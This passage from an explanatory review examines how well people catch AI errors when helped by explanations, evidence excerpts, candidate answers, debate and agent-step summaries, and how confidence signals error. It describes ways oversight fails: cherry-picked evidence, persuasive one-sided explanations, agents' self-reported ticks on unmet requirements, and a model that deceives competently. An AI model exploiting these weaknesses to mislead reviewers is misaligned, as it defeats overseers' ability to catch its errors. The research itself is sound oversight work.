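For the group with the whole article, C is ½ + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or 74%. Putting C back into either line gives F.

By this calculation, people with the explanation caught about half as many errors as people with the passages. Yet their d′ was almost the same, because they also rejected very few correct answers. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers and barely changed how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. These d′ values are calculated from group averages, and d′ is sensitive to small changes when a rate is close to zero. If the explanation group's false rejection rate were one percentage point higher or lower, its d′ would be about 1.7 or 2.1. The difference in catch rates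 is more secure, since Irons and colleagues also found that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either other group.

An employer who looked only at accuracy could easily choose the explanation. If the same rates held for the insurer's 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, assessors would be right about 92% of the time with the explanation, 89% with the whole file and 84% with passages. But they would let through about 60 wrong recommendations with the explanation, 26 with the whole file and 19 with passages.

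Irons and colleagues use older research on automation to explain the difference. Software that gathers information tends to help people, while software that also suggests the decision makes them less likely to notice its errors. In this experiment, people given the explanation trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the passage group. The explanation group missed far more errors than the other groups but were just as confident in their own judgements.

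However, the experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Participants therefore had good reason to trust a one-sided explanation, and without the article they had nothing to check it against. The result might have been better if the AI had been instructed to look for mistakes and participants could have opened the article.

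The AI sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, despite its instructions. If participants followed its explanations, they caught errors mainly when it objected, and their d′ of 1.8 reflects the AI's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as their own. In that case, warning them to be more suspicious might accomplish little, because they could not tell which favourable explanations to doubt.

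### Evidence beside a verdict

An insurer is unlikely to hide its software's recommendation from the assessor, so she would probably see it alongside the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues studied this arrangement at the University of Copenhagen with 208 online participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026). Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's prediction of whether the claim was true and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants could open two short excerpts from the evidence in the same window.

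The three groups differed only in the explanations they saw. One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the excerpts. The third saw text that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

Participants used 73.4% of the correct predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. People used 39.5% of the wrong predictions when they saw reasons for the verdict, 32.1% when they saw reasons for the uncertainty and 35.5% when they saw neither. Explanations did better here than in the CSIRO experiment, where people had no source to check them against. The Copenhagen explanations quoted from the excerpts, and some participants wrote that comparing the two helped them notice the AI's mistakes.

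These figures only approximate catch rates, because participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. In early trials, people had to answer "true" or "false", but they often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it. With the new question, someone who had found an error gave the same answer as someone who was merely unsure. Participants declined to use 64.3% of the wrong predictions, but they may have identified fewer of them as wrong. Similarly, the 26.6% of correct predictions that they did not use include some that they only wanted to research further. Choosing more research also had no consequences for participants, whereas an assessor who asks for it has to keep the file open.

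When participants reported what they had based each decision on, they mentioned the evidence 67.8% of the time, the explanation 51.8%, the verdict 41.1% and the certainty score 31.0%. Among people who saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, the difference between evidence (64.8%) and explanation (59.5%) was not significant. These reports do not show how much the evidence improved anyone's decisions, because there was no group without it for comparison.

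*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the Copenhagen researchers, includes a later version of the study with some additional analysis. Participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the decisions for which they reported using the evidence and in 64% of the others. They were also slightly more confident when they reported using it. The analysis does not separate agreement with correct predictions from agreement with wrong ones, so it does not show whether the evidence protected participants from wrong predictions. Lower agreement could mean that they caught more errors, or only that they were more cautious.

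The cause could also run the other way, with people using the evidence because they already doubted the AI. Participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence somewhat more often (a correlation of −0.29), and one wrote that they had to check the AI's claims because they didn't trust it.

Sun now reads the experiment as showing that explanations work alongside evidence rather than replacing it. The thesis acknowledges that the excerpts may have made up for weaknesses in both kinds of explanation, which would explain why the groups behaved so similarly. An experiment would have to withhold the evidence from some participants to find out what either kind of explanation contributes.

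### How often people open the evidence

In the Copenhagen experiment, 64% of participants opened both excerpts of evidence for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Explanations made participants less thorough. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Some participants evidently found the explanation sufficient, either alone or with one excerpt.

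People open links to other websites much less often. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked participants factual questions that most people can't answer from memory, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta gave each participant eight answers, four of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. According to Warren and colleagues, links reduced over-reliance, although people opened at least one only 22 to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment on health questions in which the figure was about 7%.

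Most people ignored the links, so it is unclear how the links could have reduced over-reliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the named websites mattered more than their contents. But a credible website's name beneath a wrong answer should make the answer look better supported, which would increase over-reliance. The minority who opened the links could explain the improvement if they usually found the error. The presence of sources may also have led people to think more carefully, as Kim and colleagues propose.

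In a smaller study in June 2024, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the help of ChatGPT. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then noticed the mistake after checking sources. Participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. Another four times, they checked sources and still accepted a wrong answer. The numbers are small and participants chose when to check, but the results suggest that checking sources often exposes an error, though not always.

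In the CSIRO experiment, the researchers excluded responses from people who had not opened enough of the supporting material. The catch rates therefore describe reviewers who look at that material. If assessors caught 74% of wrong recommendations when they opened the file, but opened it only a quarter of the time and otherwise accepted the recommendation, their overall catch rate would be about 18%.

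Convenience probably explains part of the gap between the Copenhagen experiment and the experiments with links. The Copenhagen participants could read the excerpts without leaving the page, and the explanations referred to them directly. Warren and colleagues also suggest that people may take fact-checking more seriously than answering general questions. Participants had up to five minutes for each claim and only eight claims to consider, and few people with a long queue of files work under those conditions.

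### Who selects the evidence

A reviewer who sees only part of the evidence depends on whoever chose that part. In the CSIRO experiment, the selection mattered most for answers that drew on several parts of an article. For short answers, such as a location, people were about equally accurate whether they had the article, the passages or the explanation. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the whole article did significantly better than people with the explanation. People with the passages fell in between, and they did not do significantly worse than people with the whole article after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

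People with passages also accepted fewer of the longer answers than people with the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants may have preferred to reject an answer when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm it, but they regard this analysis as exploratory. The result fits an earlier study they cite, by Bradley Butcher and colleagues, in which extracted passages made people faster but also caused them to miss more of the key information.

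The way the paragraphs were selected could add to the problem. The search program looked for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer and with the name of the category, such as "threats to the animal". A wrong location is easy to spot because none of the paragraphs will support it. But if an answer lists two threats and omits a third, the program is more likely to select paragraphs about the two listed, and the reader may never see a paragraph about the third.

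The same could happen with the water claim. After classifying the damage as a slow leak, the software might search the plumber's report for support and quote sentences about corrosion, staining and a damp smell, but omit a later page where the plumber wrote that the pipe split during a hard frost. The assessor could confirm that all three quotations are genuine and still approve a wrong refusal.

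The experiments with favourable results all gave participants evidence that had been selected reasonably honestly. Google DeepMind's fact-checker was trained on demonstrations by people who had received thorough fact-checking instructions, software confirmed that its quotations were verbatim, and participants could search the web for anything it had missed. Kim and colleagues made sure that the linked pages contained correct information, even when Theta's answer was wrong. The Copenhagen researchers chose their excerpts from a research data set and told participants to assume that the excerpts were reasonably reliable.

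A selector that favours one conclusion could do much more damage. Sun warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, that people may be less able to detect it in long or complex documents, and that more capable models may write more persuasive and misleading explanations. Such a selector could also exploit a weakness seen in some of the Copenhagen participants. Because the excerpts did not name their sources, these participants looked for other signs of reliability and gave more credit to excerpts that contained statistics.

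An insurer could reduce the danger by having its software search for the cause of the damage rather than for signs of a gradual leak, so that the search doesn't start from the AI's conclusion. It could also show each quotation within the full report, so the assessor can keep reading. Irons and colleagues recommend offering several kinds of support and letting people choose among them. But they gave each participant only one kind, so their experiment can't show whether someone who already has three convenient passages would still open the document.

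## AI assistance in judging AI outputs

The experiments with evidence used outputs that a person could check in a few minutes, such as one sentence from a chatbot or a few facts from a news article. AI systems also produce work that nobody could check so quickly. Suppose the insurer has an AI agent investigate a flooded hotel. The agent reads 400 pages of invoices and engineers' reports, looks up building rules on the web and writes a 30-page recommendation. The assessor has one afternoon to review it and no training in engineering, so the insurer might give her a second AI tool to help.

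AI developers have the same problem when they train models on people's ratings of the models' outputs. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that raters' mistakes carry over into the model, because training rewards work that looks good whether or not it is good. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways for a weaker judge, such as a person, to supervise a stronger AI system. In many of their proposals, AI helps the judge by listing candidate answers, dividing the task into parts, arguing for both sides, criticising the output or summarising what an agent did.

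### Candidate answers and subtasks

Shi and colleagues tested candidate answers and subtasks on 3,957 questions from eight data sets, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. Depending on the question, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Other questions tested their knowledge of different cultures. The researchers picked data sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so there would be plenty of errors to correct. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

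In the first condition, raters worked unaided. In the second, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in each. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Committees were right 62.5% of the time unaided, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. The help made little difference on average, but the results look very different when the questions are split by whether the model answered them correctly on its own.

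| Committee's help | Overall | When the model was right (calculated) | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (questions divided by Sonnet's answers) | 62.5% | 76.2% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 83.5% | 20.6% |
| None (questions divided by Gemini's answers) | 62.5% | 77.7% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89.2% | 21.8% |

Of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet answered 653 correctly and 347 incorrectly. With its candidate answers, committees got about 48 more of the 653 right but about 56 fewer of the 347, a net loss of eight. With Gemini's subtasks, they got about 73 more of the 653 right but about 53 fewer of the 347, a net gain of 20. The gains came from rejecting fewer correct answers, but a committee that accepted every answer from Sonnet would have rejected none of them. The losses fell on the questions Sonnet got wrong, where a human reviewer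 is most needed.

The rates also give a rough d′, which fell from about 0.37 to 0.15 with candidate answers and went from 0.41 to 0.46 with subtasks. Subtasks therefore seem mainly to have made people readier to agree, while candidate answers may have made them worse judges as well. (Some questions had more than two possible answers, so a committee could reject the model's wrong answer and still be wrong. The calculation ignores this.)

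Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the results can't show whether subtasks are better than candidate answers or Gemini gave better help. The models could search the web when working alone on two of the data sets, but not when helping raters. This may explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions.

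Mistakes in the reference answers could exaggerate the losses. The researchers required at least 90% of the reference answers in each data set to be right. If a tenth were wrong and Sonnet answered all of those questions correctly, those questions would make up more than a quarter of its recorded errors, and help that led people to the right answer would count as harmful. In one case that looked like over-reliance, the researchers read the transcript and found that the AI agent had leaked data, as the helper had told the raters. But such cases are unlikely to be common enough to explain a drop from 37% to 21%.

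### Why the right alternative didn't help

When the model's top answer was wrong but the right answer was also on the list of candidates, raters who picked a listed answer usually picked the wrong one, even though this is a situation where a list should help. They chose the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about chatbot replies. Both kinds of question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

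Raters could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, so its rationales are the most likely cause. In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which implies that the user is male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. This reply is marked as deceptive in the answer key, and all three unaided raters agreed. Two of the three raters who had Sonnet's help called it honest, although the other candidate on their screen included the explanation that the chatbot had already implied the user was male.

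On the questions about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had no blanks to complete. Raters were therefore reviewing the model's answer in smaller pieces, which sometimes hid a correct answer from them. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after an unnamed singer and 60 years after an unnamed producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater relied on a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they arrived at three different wrong directors.

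Dividing a question into subtasks can also leave out the judgment it was meant to test. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a forerunner of the larger study, subtasks raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions that divide naturally, including factual searches and questions about long texts. On deception, the score was zero. The subtasks seem to have been about the topic of each conversation, and none involved judging whether the AI was being deceptive. The study used subtasks only for questions on which the model was least confident, so the zero comes from about 30 questions at most. The model also combined the subtask answers into the final answer, so people had no chance to judge the whole. Showing people two candidate answers raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the low-confidence questions, mostly because people adopted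 correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

In the larger study, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions, based on legislation and medical sources, about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. Few raters would know this material, and the models were much more accurate on it, so the help gave raters information they lacked. People who judged detailed robot plans already did well without help. With help, they approved more of both the safe and the unsafe plans. They correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

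### Arguments for both answers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate is meant to favor the side with the true answer, because that side can point out what is false in the other side's case.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that a single exchange of arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, other teams found that debate led to better judgements than consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer. But the researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always trusted it was right only half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing debate with open consultancy, in which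 the AI argues for the answer it considers correct. This is a harder comparison because people can score highly by simply deferring to the AI. It is also closer to what real reviewers usually face.

One study tested 192 people on questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had got exactly three of the four right when asked directly. Everyone could question it in a chat, and half first read its arguments for both answers. People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the first group's accuracy did not improve significantly more than the second's. Both groups scored below the 75% that the AI got when asked directly.

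On the question GPT-3.5 got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They found no corresponding loss of accuracy on the questions the AI got right.

This seems to conflict with the results for candidate answers, which also showed people a case for more than one answer. The results may differ because the studies used different comparison groups. Recchia and colleagues compared people who had AI advice with people who had the same advice plus arguments for both sides, whereas Shi and colleagues compared people who had candidate answers with people who had no help. Seeing both sides could therefore undo some of the harm of one-sided advice but still leave people worse at catching errors than they would be alone. At Google DeepMind, arguments for both verdicts did not help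 fact-checkers either.

People overcame GPT-3.5's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those, it had given the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. People can spot a contradiction without knowing contract law, but Recchia and colleagues warn that relying on contradictions would fail against a model that made consistent mistakes or deceived people competently.

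### Research that confirmed wrong answers

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated this again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using other AI tools. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research into its answer.

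The guidance did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. They would have scored about the same by accepting every answer, since GPT-4 was right on 75%. Both groups had more confidence in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong.

Finding no mistakes in an answer is a good reason to grow more confident in it if the search would usually have revealed one. The freelancers moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research was of some use. But a layperson can read about surgery for 20 minutes without finding the one fact that rules an answer out, and many of the freelancers treated finding nothing as confirmation. One participant became more certain of a wrong answer after finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

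The research questions were part of the problem. Legal, medical and language experts judged that only 39% would help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. Every wrong answer came with at least one useful question, but the freelancers had no way to tell which questions were useful. An assessor could have the same trouble with a helper that suggested six things to look up about the flooded hotel. She might spend the afternoon confirming that the pipes were copper and never check when the water was turned off.

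Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web without seeing any AI answer, and also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment. These results show that diligent people could find many of the answers without AI, and that GPT-4's reasoning added little. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so the results can't show that seeing the AI's answer did harm.

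### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, and the researchers credited this partly to people cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and examined what people had done. They report the results in the 2025 paper and its shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026).

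On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examination exposed errors. People sent an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with 3.61 messages before right answers and 5.80 before wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

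This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never evaluates an answer. Suppose someone knows half the answers in a quiz with four options per question and guesses the rest. She scores 62.5% alone. A model scores 70% on both halves. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on everything else, she scores 85%, but she hasn't caught any of the model's errors on the questions she copied. If a better model correctly answers every question she knows and 90% of the rest, it scores 95% with or without her. The advantage disappears once the model can answer everything she can. She can then contribute only by recognising a wrong answer to a question she couldn't have answered herself.

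The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which could produce the same pattern. The pattern was also absent from the other half of the experiment, where people answered questions about stories too long to read in the time they had. Few could have known those answers beforehand, so their success needs another explanation. The experiment that Fok and Weld counted as a success for checkable explanations also used long texts, so the new analysis does not overturn that result.

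### The record of an agent's steps

An agent that works on a computer leaves a record of its work, including the pages it opened, the buttons it clicked and its reasons for each step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find mistakes in such records. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the web pages it visits.

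In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and could step in at any point. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Half of the people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The estimate was in the record, among many lines of text that participants found tiring to read.

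The second study compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But people's reasons for accepting wrong results suggest that the kind of summary mattered too. They often wrote that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a flowchart shows the process but not how well the agent carried out each step.

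For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Each entry linked to the relevant text and screenshots, and each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Every participant judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and two results in each set were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below were calculated from the published averages.

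| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful gain. None of the rise came from catching more errors. People found errors faster, though with so few participants this could be due to chance. The interface also left people who missed an error more confident in their answers, on average, than people who caught one.

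The ticks probably contributed to this. The researchers filled them in by hand according to the agent's own account, so if the agent falsely reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Participants may have mistaken the ticks for test results.

The list of assumptions, by contrast, showed people decisions they might not have thought to look for. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay less, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. A family could check that assumption without inspecting any screenshots. Participants praised the list and sometimes used it to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps tends to leave out.

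### A fault to check or another opinion

If a second AI also recommends refusing a claim, the value of its opinion to the assessor depends on how accurate it is and whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the models and unaided people. Someone who could always pick the right answer when either source had it would score 74.9% with the two models, but 78% to 79% with one model and a human committee. An unaided person can therefore be a more useful second opinion than a more accurate AI, but much of that value is lost if the person reads the first AI's answer beforehand.

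Nobody can judge perfectly when to believe the human and when to believe the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

A second AI might instead tell the assessor that the recommendation dates the leak to October, but page two of the plumber's report says the pipe split in January. She can check that page without trusting either AI.

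Suppose an AI critic reviews the insurer's 1,000 recommendations and objects to 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 270 of the 900 right ones. If the critic offers only opinions, an assessor who follows every objection stops 80 errors but also rejects 270 good recommendations. If each objection names a page that settles the matter, she can open the 350 files and see which objections are right. She then stops the same 80 errors without rejecting any good recommendations, even though the critic is no more accurate.

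CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2024 for finding bugs in AI-written code, improved people's performance, but according to Shi and colleagues' summary, people working with it did no better than the model alone. People can improve on a critic only if they can tell which of its objections are sound, and that may take as much skill as finding the bug. Recchia and colleagues wrote in the conference version of their paper that they knew of no public test in which such a method, with human judges, had beaten open consultancy by a frontier model. They added that their own failures involved simple methods and are little evidence of whether better ones would work.

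Even when every objection is easy to check, the critic in the example misses 20 errors. The assessor has no page to open for those errors, and she may take the lack of an objection as a sign that the recommendation is sound, just as the freelancers did when their research found nothing to contradict GPT-4.

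## Confidence as a sign of error

An assessor who can't open every file can use doubt to choose which ones to open. She may be unsure of her own decision on the water claim, she may distrust the software, or the screen may show that the software is only 60% confident. One kind of doubt can be present without the others. For example, an assessor who distrusts the software in general may still be certain that this pipe leaked slowly. Each kind of doubt helps her find errors only if it is greater when the recommendation is wrong.

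### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the person or system is right. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains, a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is right about 70% of the time. A system that states 80% confidence in every case and is right in 80% of them is also perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help reviewers find the errors.

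Confidence scores can help identify errors only if they discriminate between right and wrong answers. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A system that always states 80% confidence gets 0.5. If the scores follow the bell curves that d′ assumes, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), so a d′ of 1.39 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84.

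Suppose the insurer's software gives 800 of its 1,000 recommendations a confidence score of 98% and the other 200 a score of 58%. If 784 of the 800 and 116 of the 200 are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.86. If the scores for the same two groups were 99% and 95%, they would be far too high for the 200, but the AUROC would still be 0.86. The insurer could correct this overconfidence by comparing past scores with past outcomes and relabelling 95% as 58%. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because no relabelling can separate right from wrong recommendations that have the same score.

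### What users think a language model knows

Language models can often distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones better than their users can. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct. Users don't normally see the model's probability, and the people in the study read only the question and the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

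The models' probabilities distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78) than people's estimates did (0.59 to 0.60). On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. With GPT-3.5, people's confidence in the answers differed from the model's accuracy by an average of about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. The figures might differ for everyday questions.

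A second set of experiments varied the length of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model but no better at telling when it was right. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. When they analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace a wrong answer with the right one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. An assessor is better placed to act on an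 explanation that sounds unsure, because she can read the plumber's report.

It is unclear why the default explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities warrant. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may favour convincing explanations, or that the model may write text to support an answer it has already committed to.

### Lower trust, but half the errors accepted

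In a pilot study from October 2026, clinicians trusted wrong AI advice less than correct advice but still accepted half of the wrong advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) gave 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases each. Every case came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, which were correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost ten points.

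Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), after adjustment for case difficulty and other factors. Yet participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones. The catch rate was 50% and the false rejection rate was 16%, which gives a d′ of about 0.98. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted the 50 cases with no recorded decision as rejections. Without those cases, the rates are 48% and 13%, and d′ is about 1.08.

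The trust scores help explain how both results can be true. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical nurse's trust in an easier case is about 4.8 for a correct recommendation and about 4.0, the middle of the scale, for a wrong one. Lower trust stops an error only if it falls far enough for the reviewer to reject the recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues point out that the averages don't show that participants recognised errors and accepted them anyway. The trust score is also not fully separate from the decision, because participants gave both on the same screen and one of the three trust questions asked how likely they were to act on the advice.

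In an exploratory analysis, wrong advice reduced trust more among participants with over ten years' experience, and less in cases that participants found difficult. If larger studies confirm the second result, a drop in trust is a weaker sign of error in difficult cases, where reviewers most need one. The pilot is limited evidence about clinical practice because nobody verified the participants' credentials, nurses don't ordinarily make all of these diagnoses, and the AI was wrong more than half the time, which few hospitals would accept.

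Differences in trust can also make sense across a profession but be little help in judging a particular AI recommendation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that experienced clinicians trusted AI less than their juniors, who had more to gain from its help. But individual clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

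### How aided people judge their own answers

An assessor might ignore the software's confidence and rely on her own. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own answers when an AI has helped them. Participants solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and finally estimated how many they had got right. In the second of two studies, 245 people had to consult ChatGPT on every problem and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised both groups extra pay for an accurate estimate.

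| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people with ChatGPT and people without it both overestimated their scores by nearly four problems, although the paper attributes the overestimates to the AI. The two groups were also about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but people with ChatGPT were more confident in their wrong answers than people without it were in their right ones. An assessor who seeks a second opinion whenever her confidence drops below 80 would therefore seek fewer once she had the AI, including on claims she had got wrong.

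Wrong advice can raise people's confidence even when they would otherwise admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because their AI nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In one experiment that did not pay for accuracy, people with access to the AI declined 1% of the time, compared with 17% for people without it. Their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for the group without AI, but they were right only 10% of the time, compared with 28%. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with the AI were right 17% of the time but still declined only 2% of the time.

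The AI was almost always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether correct advice would have raised confidence more. Other experiments varied whether the AI was right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that consulting an AI raised confidence even after its errors. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who labelled news articles became more confident after seeing an AI's labels, whether or not those labels matched the reference answers. Medical studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, an earlier version of the scoping review, cites two studies in which wrong advice made users less confident in their decisions and one in which it did not.

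A reviewer who is confident in her own answer before seeing the AI's can be less likely to follow the AI when the two conflict. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. This helps if her initial answer was right but makes her harder to correct if it was wrong.

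### Numbers and words for uncertainty

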